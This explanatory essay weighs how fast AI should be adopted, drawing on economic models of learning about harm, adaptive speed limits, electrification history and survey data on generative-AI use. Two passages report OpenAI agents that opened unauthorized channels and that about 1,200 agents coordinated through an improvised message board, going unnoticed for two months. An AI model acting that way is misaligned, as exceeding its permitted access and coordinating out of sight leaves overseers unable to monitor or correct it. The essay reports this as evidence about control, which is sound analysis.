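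These failures concern what AI can do, and a theory of slow diffusion can still hold despite them. In his July keynote, Narayanan reported that the capability of leading models rose sharply over about two years, while their reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. Reliability here includes consistency. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed at the same 70% of tasks every time, in which case a firm can safely give it those tasks. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task, which makes it almost useless for unsupervised work. The slow gain in reliability is a good explanation of why careful institutions wait to adopt AI.

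Slow adoption does less to show that society is safe in the meantime. The critic concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor might be completely right about diffusion, but argues that slow adoption reflects institutions, not the technology they are adopting. A hospital may be cautious about an unreliable agent, while a careless firm or someone who means harm may use it anyway.

Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. In August 2026 they published early evidence from two case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. Two cases are a small sample, and each new generation of models could overturn the result.

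### Jobs and misuse as separate arguments

They answer the main objection by saying that only part of their case rests on slow diffusion. They gave this answer most fully in response to the journalist Derek Thompson, who asked whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Thompson accepted their account of jobs but thought AI's dangers could justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies may release.

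In their reply, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor separate the question of jobs from the question of misuse. They expect AI to change the labour market slowly because companies must first build products, reorganize work and deal with regulation. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. They write that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Someone can therefore accept their view of jobs and reject their view of safety, as Thompson does.

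Narayanan and Kapoor support the safety argument with the history of computer security. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers knocked out leading shopping sites. Society responded by improving browsers and operating systems, paying people to report flaws and getting better at distributing fixes, rather than by restricting access to computers. Programs that search for vulnerabilities on a scale no human could match have been free for years, and defenders have often benefited more than attackers because they have deeper access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor also recall that the American government once restricted the export of encryption software for fear of helping criminals. Courts and later administrations undid those controls, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible.

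They doubt that restricting AI models would achieve much, because models that anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best closed ones. A short delay may still be worth having if defenders use it to prepare. They don't expect this to go smoothly, and they say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk.

The separation holds for deliberate misuse but not for accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on companies and regulators to notice and correct failures in each industry, as happened with cars and aircraft, and that takes time. If AI were adopted faster than its failures could be corrected, this part of the safety argument would fail too.

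Defence against misuse also depends on diffusion, because defenders have to go through a slow adoption process that attackers avoid. A hospital has to pay for AI-assisted security testing, train people to use it and fix the flaws they find. Narayanan and Kapoor want public investment to help with this, but admit that the American government has done little so far, partly because resilience requires many agencies to cooperate, whereas a president can restrict a company by order. Speed is close to the right measure for this kind of use, because if attackers can get a new capability within a few months, a hospital that takes two years to adopt the matching defence will be exposed for most of that time.

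## The case for letting the pace follow what has been learned about harm

Hospitals should adopt AI defences quickly because they already know what attackers do to unprotected systems. For many other uses of AI, nobody yet knows how much harm will accompany the benefits. Some economists and political writers argue that the pace of adoption in these cases should depend on what people have learned so far. In the economists' models, the best pace is often between zero and the fastest possible. The economists reach different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about how people discover harm and whether adoption can then be reversed.

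### The same choice under different conditions

An invented example illustrates most of the dispute. A government decides how widely its country will use a new technology in each of two periods. With probability 0.8 the technology is good, and full use brings a net benefit of 10 per period. With probability 0.2 it is bad, and full use does net harm of 30 per period. Partial use reduces both figures proportionally. On average, full use is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 per period, so if the government could never learn more, it would adopt the technology fully at once and expect a net benefit of 4 over the two periods.

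Suppose that nobody can undo adoption, and that after one period everyone learns whether the technology is good, whatever they do. This is learning by waiting, in which people find out about harms and benefits as time passes, without wider use. A government that waits gets nothing in the first period and then adopts only if the technology is good, for an expected benefit of 0.8 × 10 = 8. It gives up an expected benefit of 2 in the first period to avoid an expected loss of 6 in the second.

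Now suppose that people can learn whether the technology is good or bad only by using it (learning by doing). A government that waits learns nothing, adopts anyway, and expects only 2. It does better with a small trial. If using the technology at 10% of full scale is enough to show whether it is good, the trial brings an expected 0.2 in the first period. In the second, the prospect of full use of a good technology adds an expected 8, and the risk of being stuck with a tenth of a bad one subtracts 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, for a total of 7.6.

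If the government can reverse adoption at no cost, immediate full use becomes the best choice. The benefit is 2 in the first period and rises to 8 in the second because the government drops the technology if it proves bad.

| Can adoption be undone? | What reveals the truth? | Full use at once | 10% trial | Waiting one period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Time alone | 4 | 7.6 | 8 |
| No | Only use | 4 | 7.6 | 2 |
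| Yes, at no cost | Time alone | 10 | 8.2 | 8 |
| Yes, at no cost | Only use | 10 | 8.2 | 2 |

The technology and the odds are the same in every row, but the best choice changes, so faster adoption is sometimes better policy and sometimes worse. A country that adopts at once gets the best possible result in the bottom two rows but loses about half of what it could have had in the top two. Its adoption figures for the first period are the same in both cases.

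Adoption is rarely either free to undo or completely permanent. If q is the chance that the country gets stuck, full use at once is worth 10 − 6q, and it stops being the best choice when q exceeds one third, whether time or use reveals the truth. A government choosing a pace would therefore need at least a rough idea of how hard it would be to go back.

### When time reveals the danger

*Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), sets out a model that later work on this question responds to. In the model, every sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may bring a disaster, which means it turns out to have many harmful uses. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some can't switch back. The paper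 gives the example of secondary schools, which might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after finding that they harm learning.

Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming, given that none has happened yet, and let λ be the rate at which it arrives if it is coming. Each quiet year is mildly reassuring, and by Bayes' rule the probability changes as

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

In this equation, how fast people learn doesn't depend on how many sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman make this assumption for simplicity, but they defend it by arguing that people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption.

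A planner who cares about the whole of society should then let a sector switch when

extra output now > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck

where η is the probability that the sector can't switch back, and the loss covers all future years. As quiet years pass, μ falls and the new technology pulls further ahead of the old one. More sectors then meet the condition, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. The best path is gradual, and it is typically slow at first and faster once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

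Their most surprising result is that faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt less of it. This holds after some date if the damage from a disaster would exceed the technology's output. One reason is that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. The other is that when output grows quickly, most of the technology's value lies far in the future, so a few years' delay loses little of it. If damages are small, faster improvement is a reason to adopt more, although the best path is still gradual. Whether AI's fast improvement is an argument for speed or for caution therefore depends on how bad the worst uses could be.

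Faster progress can also give a firm a commercial reason to hold back. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) models a company that can deploy AI, run a pilot or wait. If a system installed today could capture only a small part of later improvements, the prospect of better models makes waiting more attractive relative to deploying. A pilot beats waiting when the skills the company builds are worth more than the pilot costs. Tewari works for a venture capital firm, which might be expected to favour early deployment.

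In a numerical illustration of their model, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial probability of a disaster at 20%. This is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also count lesser misuses. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. It would do damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors using the technology could not switch back. The old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years, and if it improves by 3.8%, it should take almost 60.

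These dates depend heavily on the inputs, so they are not a timetable. The illustration assumes that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so early adopters gain nothing. In the slower-growing case, no sector then adopts for about 18 years under the formula. If the new technology is 20% better from the start, the first sectors should adopt after about three years, and adoption should be complete after about 35. The learning rate matters even more. If a coming disaster would arrive after five years on average instead of 20, the time to full adoption falls by about half, to roughly 21 years.

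Without regulation, private firms in this model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. Pervasive AI disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A uniform tax on using the technology would slow adoption in every sector but could not change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore propose a "regulatory sandbox", which lets sectors with low potential damage adopt freely and bars the others until a set date. They prove that some policy of this kind is always better than leaving firms unregulated. Such a policy would lower the overall speed of adoption, so it would be judged a bad one if speed were the yardstick.

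### When only use reveals the danger

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, instead assumes that people learn about a technology's harm by using it. In his two-period model, from *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), if a technology is harmful, the chance that people notice the harm equals the share of full use the technology reaches in the first period. At 30% of full use, that chance is 30%, and if nobody uses the technology, people learn nothing.

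When adoption is reversible, learning from use always strengthens the case for adopting early. It can even justify adopting a technology that is more likely to disappoint than to pay off in the short run. In the invented example, a government that could learn nothing should adopt only if the chance of a bad technology is below 25%. If full use reveals whether the technology is bad and reversal is free, the government should adopt whenever that chance is below 40%. Between 25% and 40%, it expects to lose in the first period, but what it learns is worth more than the loss.

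If adoption is irreversible, the effect depends on what the government believed beforehand. An optimistic government that would otherwise have adopted fully may slow down to avoid a commitment it can't reverse, while a pessimistic one that would otherwise never have adopted may allow some use to learn more.

Gans's assumption also weakens the case for small trials. In the invented example, a 10% trial was worth 7.6 because it was certain to reveal the truth. If the trial has only a one-in-ten chance of exposing a bad technology, it is worth about 2.7. The best first-period scale is then two thirds of full use, which is worth about 4.7, only a little more than full use at once. A small trial of a diagnostic tool makes sense because a few hospitals could probably discover that it misses most cases. But an effect on how students learn or how people argue about politics might appear only once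 the technology is widely used.

Gans calls Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption "lab learning". He thinks it fits drugs and building materials, which behave in use much as they did in testing, but fits AI less well when people change their behaviour in response. A laboratory might find that chatbots make assessment harder and demotivate students, but miss the new ways of learning that develop later. It might also approve a social media algorithm before its wider effects on behaviour appear. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of this research for general readers, concludes that a pause is justified only if people can learn about the harms during it, unless they are already very worried.

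This is a good challenge to anyone who proposes a pause, but it assumes that somebody is watching for the harm and will act on the warning. Torreggiani and colleagues give an example in which use revealed harm but did not lead to timely correction. Internal documents now surfacing in court indicate that social media companies knew of their platforms' damaging effects on young people and kept that knowledge to themselves. Juries did not return landmark verdicts against Meta and YouTube until 2026.

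### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

The model in *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) centers on a firm that knows more than its regulator. In the model, people can learn both by scaling the technology up and by letting time pass. Information from one source can change the meaning of information from the other, as when a side effect becomes visible only after a product has been widely used for several years.

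The argument rests on several strong assumptions. The technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which at the outset. Its scale can rise or stay the same but never fall. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator and is at least as willing to gamble as society would be, because it may keep a large share of any gains but bear only part of any harm. The regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn or exactly how far the firm's interests differ from society's.

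Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may scale up the technology in each period, which the regulator revises as information arrives. The firm pays no special tax below the cap and may not exceed it. To set the cap, the regulator works out what it would do if it controlled the technology directly and had only its own information. In the top row of the table above, it would allow no use in the first period, then full use if the technology proves good. In the second row, if a trial were known to reveal whether the technology is good, it would cap use at the trial's scale and lift the cap after a good result.

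Their first theorem is that this policy gives the best possible guarantee in the worst case. Whatever the firm learns, and however far its interests differ from society's within the assumptions, society does at least as well as it would if the regulator ran the technology itself. No other policy can guarantee more, since the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. The guarantee holds because a firm under the cap can depart from the regulator's plan only by going slower, which it will do only if it has learned something that makes the delay worthwhile. Because the firm is at least as willing to take risks as society is, news bad enough to make it hold back is also bad enough for society to gain from the delay.

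The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will stick to its policy. A policy is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where switching to another policy would do at least as well in every case and better in some. When the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy that gives the best guarantee against both kinds of uncertainty about the firm. Time-consistency matters in practice because a firm that expects the regulator to back down can change its behaviour to make that happen.

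In an earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) explain why they prefer a cap to a tax. In their model, firms learn only by developing a technology. As long as no disaster happens, a firm that pays a steady tax on further development may stay just optimistic enough to take each next step, even though society, with the same information, would prefer to stop. In the worst case, the harm to society has no limit, and a hard cap prevents this.

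The theorems support a kind of rule but don't show that it should be strict. An optimistic regulator who expects to learn nothing by waiting might set the first cap at full use. The model also leaves out a situation that worries advocates of faster diffusion. If rivals can copy what a business learns, as Goel and Pearl argued, the business may be less eager to adopt AI than society would like. A cap can't speed up adoption by a hesitant business, and Koh and Sanguanmoo's proof doesn't cover this case.

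### Delay as time to prepare

Waiting can be useful even if it teaches people nothing about the danger, because they can spend the time reducing it. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model to cover this by letting a bad technology become good as people develop safeguards, such as new laws or better safety methods. They assume wide use of the technology never speeds this up and may slow it down. An adaptive speed limit is still the best policy, but the regulator now has to estimate how quickly the safeguards will improve.

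In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models AI development rather than diffusion and asks whether a regulator can keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling while delaying progress by no more than a year. The answer depends on how productive safety research is. In Gan's scenario, the regulator cannot do this if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the central estimate. At the central estimate, the cheapest version of a plan that does safety research first costs customers 4.1% of the value of five years of AI services. If research is barely productive enough for a more cautious version to work, that version costs 13% and leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these terms.

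Workers may also need time to prepare. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) compares two paths to the same eventual level of automation, 35% of labour tasks. Adoption takes 14.6 years to climb from 10% to 90% of its final level on one path and 4.4 years on the other. Retraining capacity is limited, in the main case to about 2.6% of the workforce per year. On the faster path, displaced workers wait longer for retraining as the queue grows, and 26% of them leave the labour force, compared with 8% on the slower path.

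The faster path also brings the productivity gains forward. Levy Yeyati calculates that this path raises welfare only if the gain still to come from full adoption is at least 7.2%. The threshold is 12% for market output alone, which excludes the value of time spent not working. In his two scenarios based on OECD estimates, the gains are about 4.1% and 9.4%. The lower gain falls short of both thresholds, and the higher one meets only the threshold for welfare. The thresholds depend on how much is automated, and the one for welfare falls to 3.8% if AI eventually takes over 25% of tasks.

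This argument for a slower pace doesn't depend on a disaster or on uncertainty about whether AI is harmful. It also suggests that doubling retraining capacity could make a faster pace safe, since this would lower the welfare threshold from 7.2% to 3.4%. Firms have little reason to allow for the queue themselves, because a firm that displaces one more worker at the peak doesn't pay for the loss to other workers in the queue, which is equivalent to 1.29 years of average earnings.

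### Adoption and control

The political version of the argument emphasizes what people can control more than what they know. Torreggiani and colleagues argue that fear of losing a competitive advantage doesn't justify rapid adoption of systems that nobody can reliably control, unless safeguards that keep humans in charge match the pace of adoption.

They support this with the timing of the OpenAI incident. By OpenAI's account, its agents opened unauthorized channels in May 2026, but the company detected the activity only in mid-July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach. About 1,200 agents had coordinated through an improvised message board. If a leading developer can miss this for two months in its own security evaluation, an ordinary firm using similar agents may well take longer to notice a problem.

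Torreggiani and colleagues also recall that industrialists of the steam age said rapid innovation made rules obsolete, while deadly boiler explosions remained frequent into the early 1900s. Everyone knew that boilers could explode, so more evidence that they could would not have helped much. Control was missing, and in such cases adopting a technology more widely in order to learn does little to help.

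They offer their own project, the Global Inclusive Education Ecosystem, as a contemporary model. It brings teachers, students and technology companies together to test AI in education before it spreads, which resembles a small trial under learning by doing. But asking that safeguards "match" the pace of adoption doesn't settle how much control is enough, and a regulator would have to decide that separately for a homework assistant and for an agent with access to a bank's systems.

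In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) disputes the usual political objection that a country that slows down will lose to one that doesn't. Abiri argues that a lead gained by dropping safety rules would be short-lived, because the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. This is a strong argument against racing to build the best model, but a weaker one against Ding's case for wide use, since a rival can't copy within a year the skills that wide use requires.

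### What regulators would have to know

A regulator using any of these models needs to know how likely harm is, how bad it would be, how people will discover it and whether they can reverse course. Small differences in these estimates can change the answer. In the top row of the table, waiting is better than full use only if the chance of a bad technology is above one in seven. Koh and Sanguanmoo note in their 2024 paper that experts and forecasters disagree widely about extreme risks from AI. The estimate three quarters of the way up the range is about 100 times the one a quarter of the way up. Given that disagreement, a regulator may have no solid basis for judging which side of a threshold the technology is on.

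Acemoglu and Lensman reply that regulators already have something to work from. The EU's AI Act, for example, treats some uses as high-risk, including critical infrastructure, employment decisions and law enforcement. This is a reasonable defence of deciding which sectors should go first, but it does less to justify a particular date for the others. Acemoglu and Lensman also acknowledge "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the numbers that determine the best path.

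Koh and Sanguanmoo's answer is more ambitious, since their speed limit works without knowing what the firm will learn. The regulator still has to quantify its own beliefs and the harm and benefit to society, and if those estimates are badly wrong, the limit will be too. Revising the limit helps if evidence reaches the regulator quickly, but it may not. Koh and Sanguanmoo describe a short run in which companies learn and develop technology faster than regulators can respond. Gans adds that countries can learn from each other's experience, which gives each a reason to let another go first and may result in too little learning.

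### Who sets the cap, and who pays for the delay

A cap on growth benefits companies that have already grown. If a regulator divides permitted use according to current market share, a newcomer with a safer product may be unable to expand, and established companies will have a reason to keep the cap tight. They could also lobby for a loose cap if they expect to profit from growth. The three models do little to address either risk, because in each, the planner or regulator wants what is best for society. Gans mentions regulatory capture only briefly, as a possible problem with licensing private companies to regulate AI. Koh and Sanguanmoo, whose model has a single firm, leave democratic debate to settle where the limits should be, who should decide and how to enforce them.

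Acemoglu and Lensman's sandbox may be somewhat harder to abuse, since every company in a sector faces the same date. Whole industries would still have a strong interest in how they are classified.

Delay can also harm people. In the top row of the table, waiting is the best choice even though the technology is good four times out of five, and in those cases society loses a full period's benefit. If the technology is a better way to diagnose cancer, some patients die who would have lived. The three models include these losses, but they add benefits and harms together regardless of whether the same people receive both. They may also understate the losses from caution, because rules can discourage invention as well as adoption. Gans cites research on medical implants in which patenting fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

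Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge the strength of this argument. They wrote in 2024 that holding up progress forever would be "a different kind of tragedy". In the 2026 paper they say they now think the 2023 open letter was premature in calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Their reasons are that more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and that building them had taught people a great deal. But that version of the paper is dated 2 June 2026, when OpenAI's agents had already begun to open their unauthorized channels and nobody had yet noticed, so the absence of known harm was weaker evidence than it seemed. Hindsight is also a harsh test of caution, because in the invented example even a government that is right to wait will look premature four times out of five.

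## What electricity, computers and the internet show about the value of speed

In the invented example, a government that delays a good technology by one period loses a full period's benefit. The first premise of the case for judging AI rules by speed is that AI produces benefits when people use it, so delay is harmful. Both assume that the benefit begins when use begins. Earlier general-purpose technologies give good reason to doubt this. In *Technological Breakthroughs and Productivity Growth*, Edquist and Henrekson (2006) found a long lag between invention and a substantial rise in productivity growth for steam power, electricity and information technology.

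If such a lag arises mainly because people are slow to adopt the technology, faster adoption would shorten it, so the lag is not an argument against speed. But if people take years to learn to use the technology well after adopting it, rushing them to adopt it may achieve little.

### Electric motors in factories built for steam

The best-known study of this problem is "The Dynamo and the Computer", a paper that the economic historian Paul David presented in 1990. (A dynamo is an electric generator.) David wanted to persuade economists that they could learn about computers from the history of electricity. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet, as History News Network recounts, an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. American factory productivity didn't surge until the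 1920s, about four decades after the first stations.

The reason has to do with the layout of steam-age factories. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes this layout using accounts from engineers and factory owners of the time. A single steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling on every floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The whole network turned all day even if only a few machines were working, and one breakdown could stop the entire factory. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whether or not that suited the order of the work.

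The first factories to electrify mostly replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. In the 1890s some factories switched to group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for a group of machines, so one department could run while the others stood idle. Unit drive gave every machine its own motor and made the shafts unnecessary.

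Firms that changed only their source of power gained little. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel for power was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production, so the saving came to less than 1% of total costs. Rearranging the factory brought much larger gains. Once the shafts were gone, managers could place machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and put up lighter buildings. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported in 1901 that output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. He was summarizing manufacturers' own reports, and satisfied manufacturers were presumably more likely to report. Still, some firms seem to have had these gains about twenty years before the national surge.

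Most firms took longer because their old factories still worked and scrapping them would have lost money, as David and Wright (1999) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*. Electricity also did not become much cheaper until after about 1914 to 1917, when regional utilities with large power stations cut their prices in real terms. In the 1920s, conditions for investment were good, and many firms built new factories designed for unit drive. Total factor productivity (output relative to the combined input of labour and capital) had grown by less than 1% a year in American manufacturing for about three decades. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups.

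Anyone who judged policy by the spread of electric motors would have declared it a success well before most of the benefit arrived. Electric motors made up less than 5% of factories' capacity for driving machinery in 1899 and just over half in 1919. During those twenty years, according to the figures Devine uses, output per unit of capital fell by about 30%. It then rose by about 50% in the 1920s, as the motors' share climbed to nearly 80%.

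Electricity was probably an important cause of the surge. David and Wright find that industries that electrified more also tended to raise output per unit of capital more, and that this correlation strengthened over the 1920s. But the labour market changed at the same time. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the real hourly wage of industrial workers was 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright attribute the surge to the two changes together, so we can't tell from their study how large it would have been with electricity alone.

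### Britain's faster electrification

Ding uses the same history to explain part of the rise of the United States, and Britain is a useful comparison. After the First World War, electric power spread faster through British factories than through American ones. Parliament set up a Central Electricity Board in 1926, and builders completed most of a national grid between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the 1930s, British manufacturing was about as electrified as American.

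Britain's productivity gains were much smaller than America's. Total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by 0.6% a year before the war and by 1.9% a year from 1924 to 1937, far below the American rate in the 1920s. David and Wright conclude that faster diffusion does not automatically bring faster productivity growth. One explanation they offer is that American high schools were producing many young people who could read instructions, handle numbers and keep adjusting to new routines, while Britain's apprenticeships were in decline and no new form of technical schooling had replaced them.

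The comparison is good evidence against the idea that the faster country must gain more, but weak evidence about why Britain gained less, because the two countries differed in too many other ways. British manufacturers lost export markets in the 1920s and had to cope with an overvalued pound. Britain was also faster partly because it started late, and a follower can copy a well-developed technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. The comparison does offer some support for the first premise, since British productivity growth accelerated as factories electrified.

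Public decisions affected the pace in both countries, mainly through the supply of power. In the United States, regulation of utilities largely moved from individual towns to the states, which helped utilities build regional networks. Such a reform would have added few motors in its first year, but it made motors much more worthwhile later.

### Computers and the missing productivity

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists came to call this the productivity paradox. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, reports that American total factor productivity grew by about 1.4% a year from 1929 to 1966 and by only 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989. Growth in output per hour also slowed before it recovered. It averaged 0.83% a year from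 1988 to 1996, about half a percentage point less than in the previous 16 years, although businesses were buying computers in enormous numbers.

David describes three explanations, with different implications for the value of speed. Some economists thought the statistics missed real improvements, such as better and newer products. If so, the benefits of computers arrived sooner than the figures showed, which favours the first premise. Others thought enthusiasts had oversold computers. Daniel Sichel, for example, estimated that hardware and software together added only about 0.26 percentage points a year to growth between 1987 and 1993, because they were still a small part of the economy's capital. If that is right, buying computers faster would have brought only a modest benefit.

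David preferred the explanation that the economy was in the middle of a long transition. Computers needed new skills, new ways of organizing firms, new forms of property and new regulation. Such changes typically take decades, and some of the money spent along the way goes to approaches that fail. If he was right, buying computers faster would have put more of them into offices that still worked in the old way. The personal computer may have made the problem worse. David and Wright argue that its makers emphasized a machine that could do anything, which left it poorly suited to its users' particular tasks, so each firm had to do much of the adapting.

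Productivity growth picked up from 1997, and by January 2000, when David was writing, output per hour was growing by about 2% a year. Many economists were still waiting to see whether this was more than a temporary upswing. The faster growth lasted until about the middle of the decade and then faded, even though computers and internet connections continued to spread. The recovery fits David's account of a delayed payoff, but it would also fit a benefit that simply grew as computers became a larger part of the economy. National figures can't separate these explanations, because spending on computers and changes in how firms worked happened together.

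In David and Wright's analogy, the American economy of the late 1980s had computerized about as far as its factories had electrified at the beginning of the twentieth century, so it was too early to be disappointed in computers. But they warned that the resemblance might be a coincidence and did not mean a surge had to follow. The same warning applies to anyone who expects AI to bring a boom after a few disappointing years because electricity did.

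### Early arrival and intensive use

Cross-country studies can compare early adopters with late ones. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They measured speed by adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country, which averaged 45 years. According to their 2008 draft, a technology invented ten years after another had a lag 4.3 years shorter on average, and this acceleration began long before digital technology.

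They inferred these lags from the shape of each country's curve. Their measures of use grow steeply soon after a technology arrives and then more slowly, so a country whose curve is still steep at a late date probably started late. This method dates the adoption of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. These dates are estimates from a model, and in the draft the estimates were plausible and precise for about two thirds of the 1,278 technology-country pairs.

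To find out how much lags might matter for income, Comin and Hobijn supposed that they were the only reason countries differ. The predicted gap in income per person between country i and the United States, in logarithms, is then

g / (1 − α) × (lag in country i − lag in the United States)

where g is the yearly growth in productivity and α is the share of income that goes to capital. With their values of 1.4% for g and 0.3 for α, each additional year of lag costs about 2% of income, and a country that adopts 20 years later than the United States would be about a third poorer. The gaps this formula predicts are about a quarter of the real ones, which is why Comin and Hobijn conclude that differences in adoption account for at least 25% of differences in income per person.

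This is probably the best historical evidence for the first premise. The major economic success stories fit it too. Japan's income per person rose from 42% of the average for today's industrialized countries in 1870 to 26% above it in 1980. Over the same period, its adoption lags went from much longer than theirs to shorter. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan also caught up in both income and speed of adoption. But the formula assumes that a shorter lag raises income by a given amount, so it can't be evidence that shorter lags raise income. Good schools or a competent government might make a country both quick to adopt and rich. Comin and Hobijn left the causes of the lags to later research.

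A lag measures only when a technology arrives. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) also estimates how intensively each country uses a technology, based on how much equipment it has or how much it produces with the technology, after allowing for its income. The paper covers 25 technologies in 139 countries. The table gives some of the estimates, with the logarithmic figures for intensity converted into percentages.

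| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag | Typical intensity of use, as a share of the Western average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 years | 75% |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 46 years | 71% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 years | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 55% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47% |

Over two centuries, poor countries narrowed the gap in how soon they adopted new technologies, but the gap in how intensively they used them widened. This trend is uneven, and the gap is larger for cars than for the internet. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that in the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. In Comin and Mestieri's model, differences in diffusion account for about 75% of this increase. Late adoption explains much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and less intensive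 use explains the divergence in the twentieth. A twentieth-century government that measured speed by when technologies arrived could therefore have reported steady progress while its people fell further behind in income.

Supporters of the yardstick could respond by measuring how fast intensity of use grows. That would be an improvement, but low intensity can have many causes. Comin and Mestieri's measure reflects everything that makes a country use a technology more or less than expected, including taxes, missing roads, scarce credit and pressure from groups that want to keep the technology out. They don't try to explain why use diverged. A government that found its country using a technology too little would still not know whether its rules were the cause.

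Using a technology intensively is also different from using it productively. A shop that gets an internet connection can answer emails the same day, but to sell online it needs a way to take payments, a record of its stock and reliable delivery. A count of connections doesn't change when the shop adds these, and a count of computers gives equal weight to one that runs a warehouse and one that runs games. For the internet, then, early arrival is a poor guide to how much people use the connection, which may itself be a poor guide to what a business gains from it.

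Newer technologies may be spreading faster and more evenly. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this research to 31 technologies for the United Nations' World Intellectual Property Organization. The average adoption lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. Intensity of use in developing economies still averages 53% of the level in advanced ones, but Fink and colleagues find signs that the gap is closing for the post-2000 technologies. The gap might also close for AI, particularly where people can reach it through phones they already own.

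### Is AI spreading faster than computers and the internet did?

The usual evidence that generative AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies comes from *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* by Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), which reports nationally representative surveys of more than 10,000 Americans in August and November 2024. They counted from the first mass-market version of each technology, using the IBM PC of 1981 for personal computers and the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in 1995. By that count, people took up generative AI faster than PCs or the internet, but at work it spread about as fast as the PC. From the same surveys, they estimated that about 40% of adults used generative AI but that it helped in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Only 23% of workers had used it for their job in the previous week, and 9% used it every working day.

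These figures are now out of date. A later version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-assisted time saved at work so far* (2025), raised the range to 1–5% of hours and put the savings at 1.4% of all working time. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) explain in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* that they have repeated the survey every quarter. The latest results appear in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, and in The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*.

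| Measure, for employed Americans aged 18 to 64 | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use generative AI for their job | 33.3% | 45.2% |
| Used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Working hours with help from AI | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Working hours saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

The quarterly series starts higher than the first estimates for 2024, so it is safer to compare its figures only with each other. They suggest that more workers are using AI and that they are using it for more of their working time. The share of workers who used AI in the past week grew by 39%, while the share of hours in which it helped them grew by 54%. But time savings grew by only about 38%, so the saving per assisted hour fell slightly, from about 23 minutes to 21. People may be extending AI to tasks where it helps less, or they may be guessing differently.

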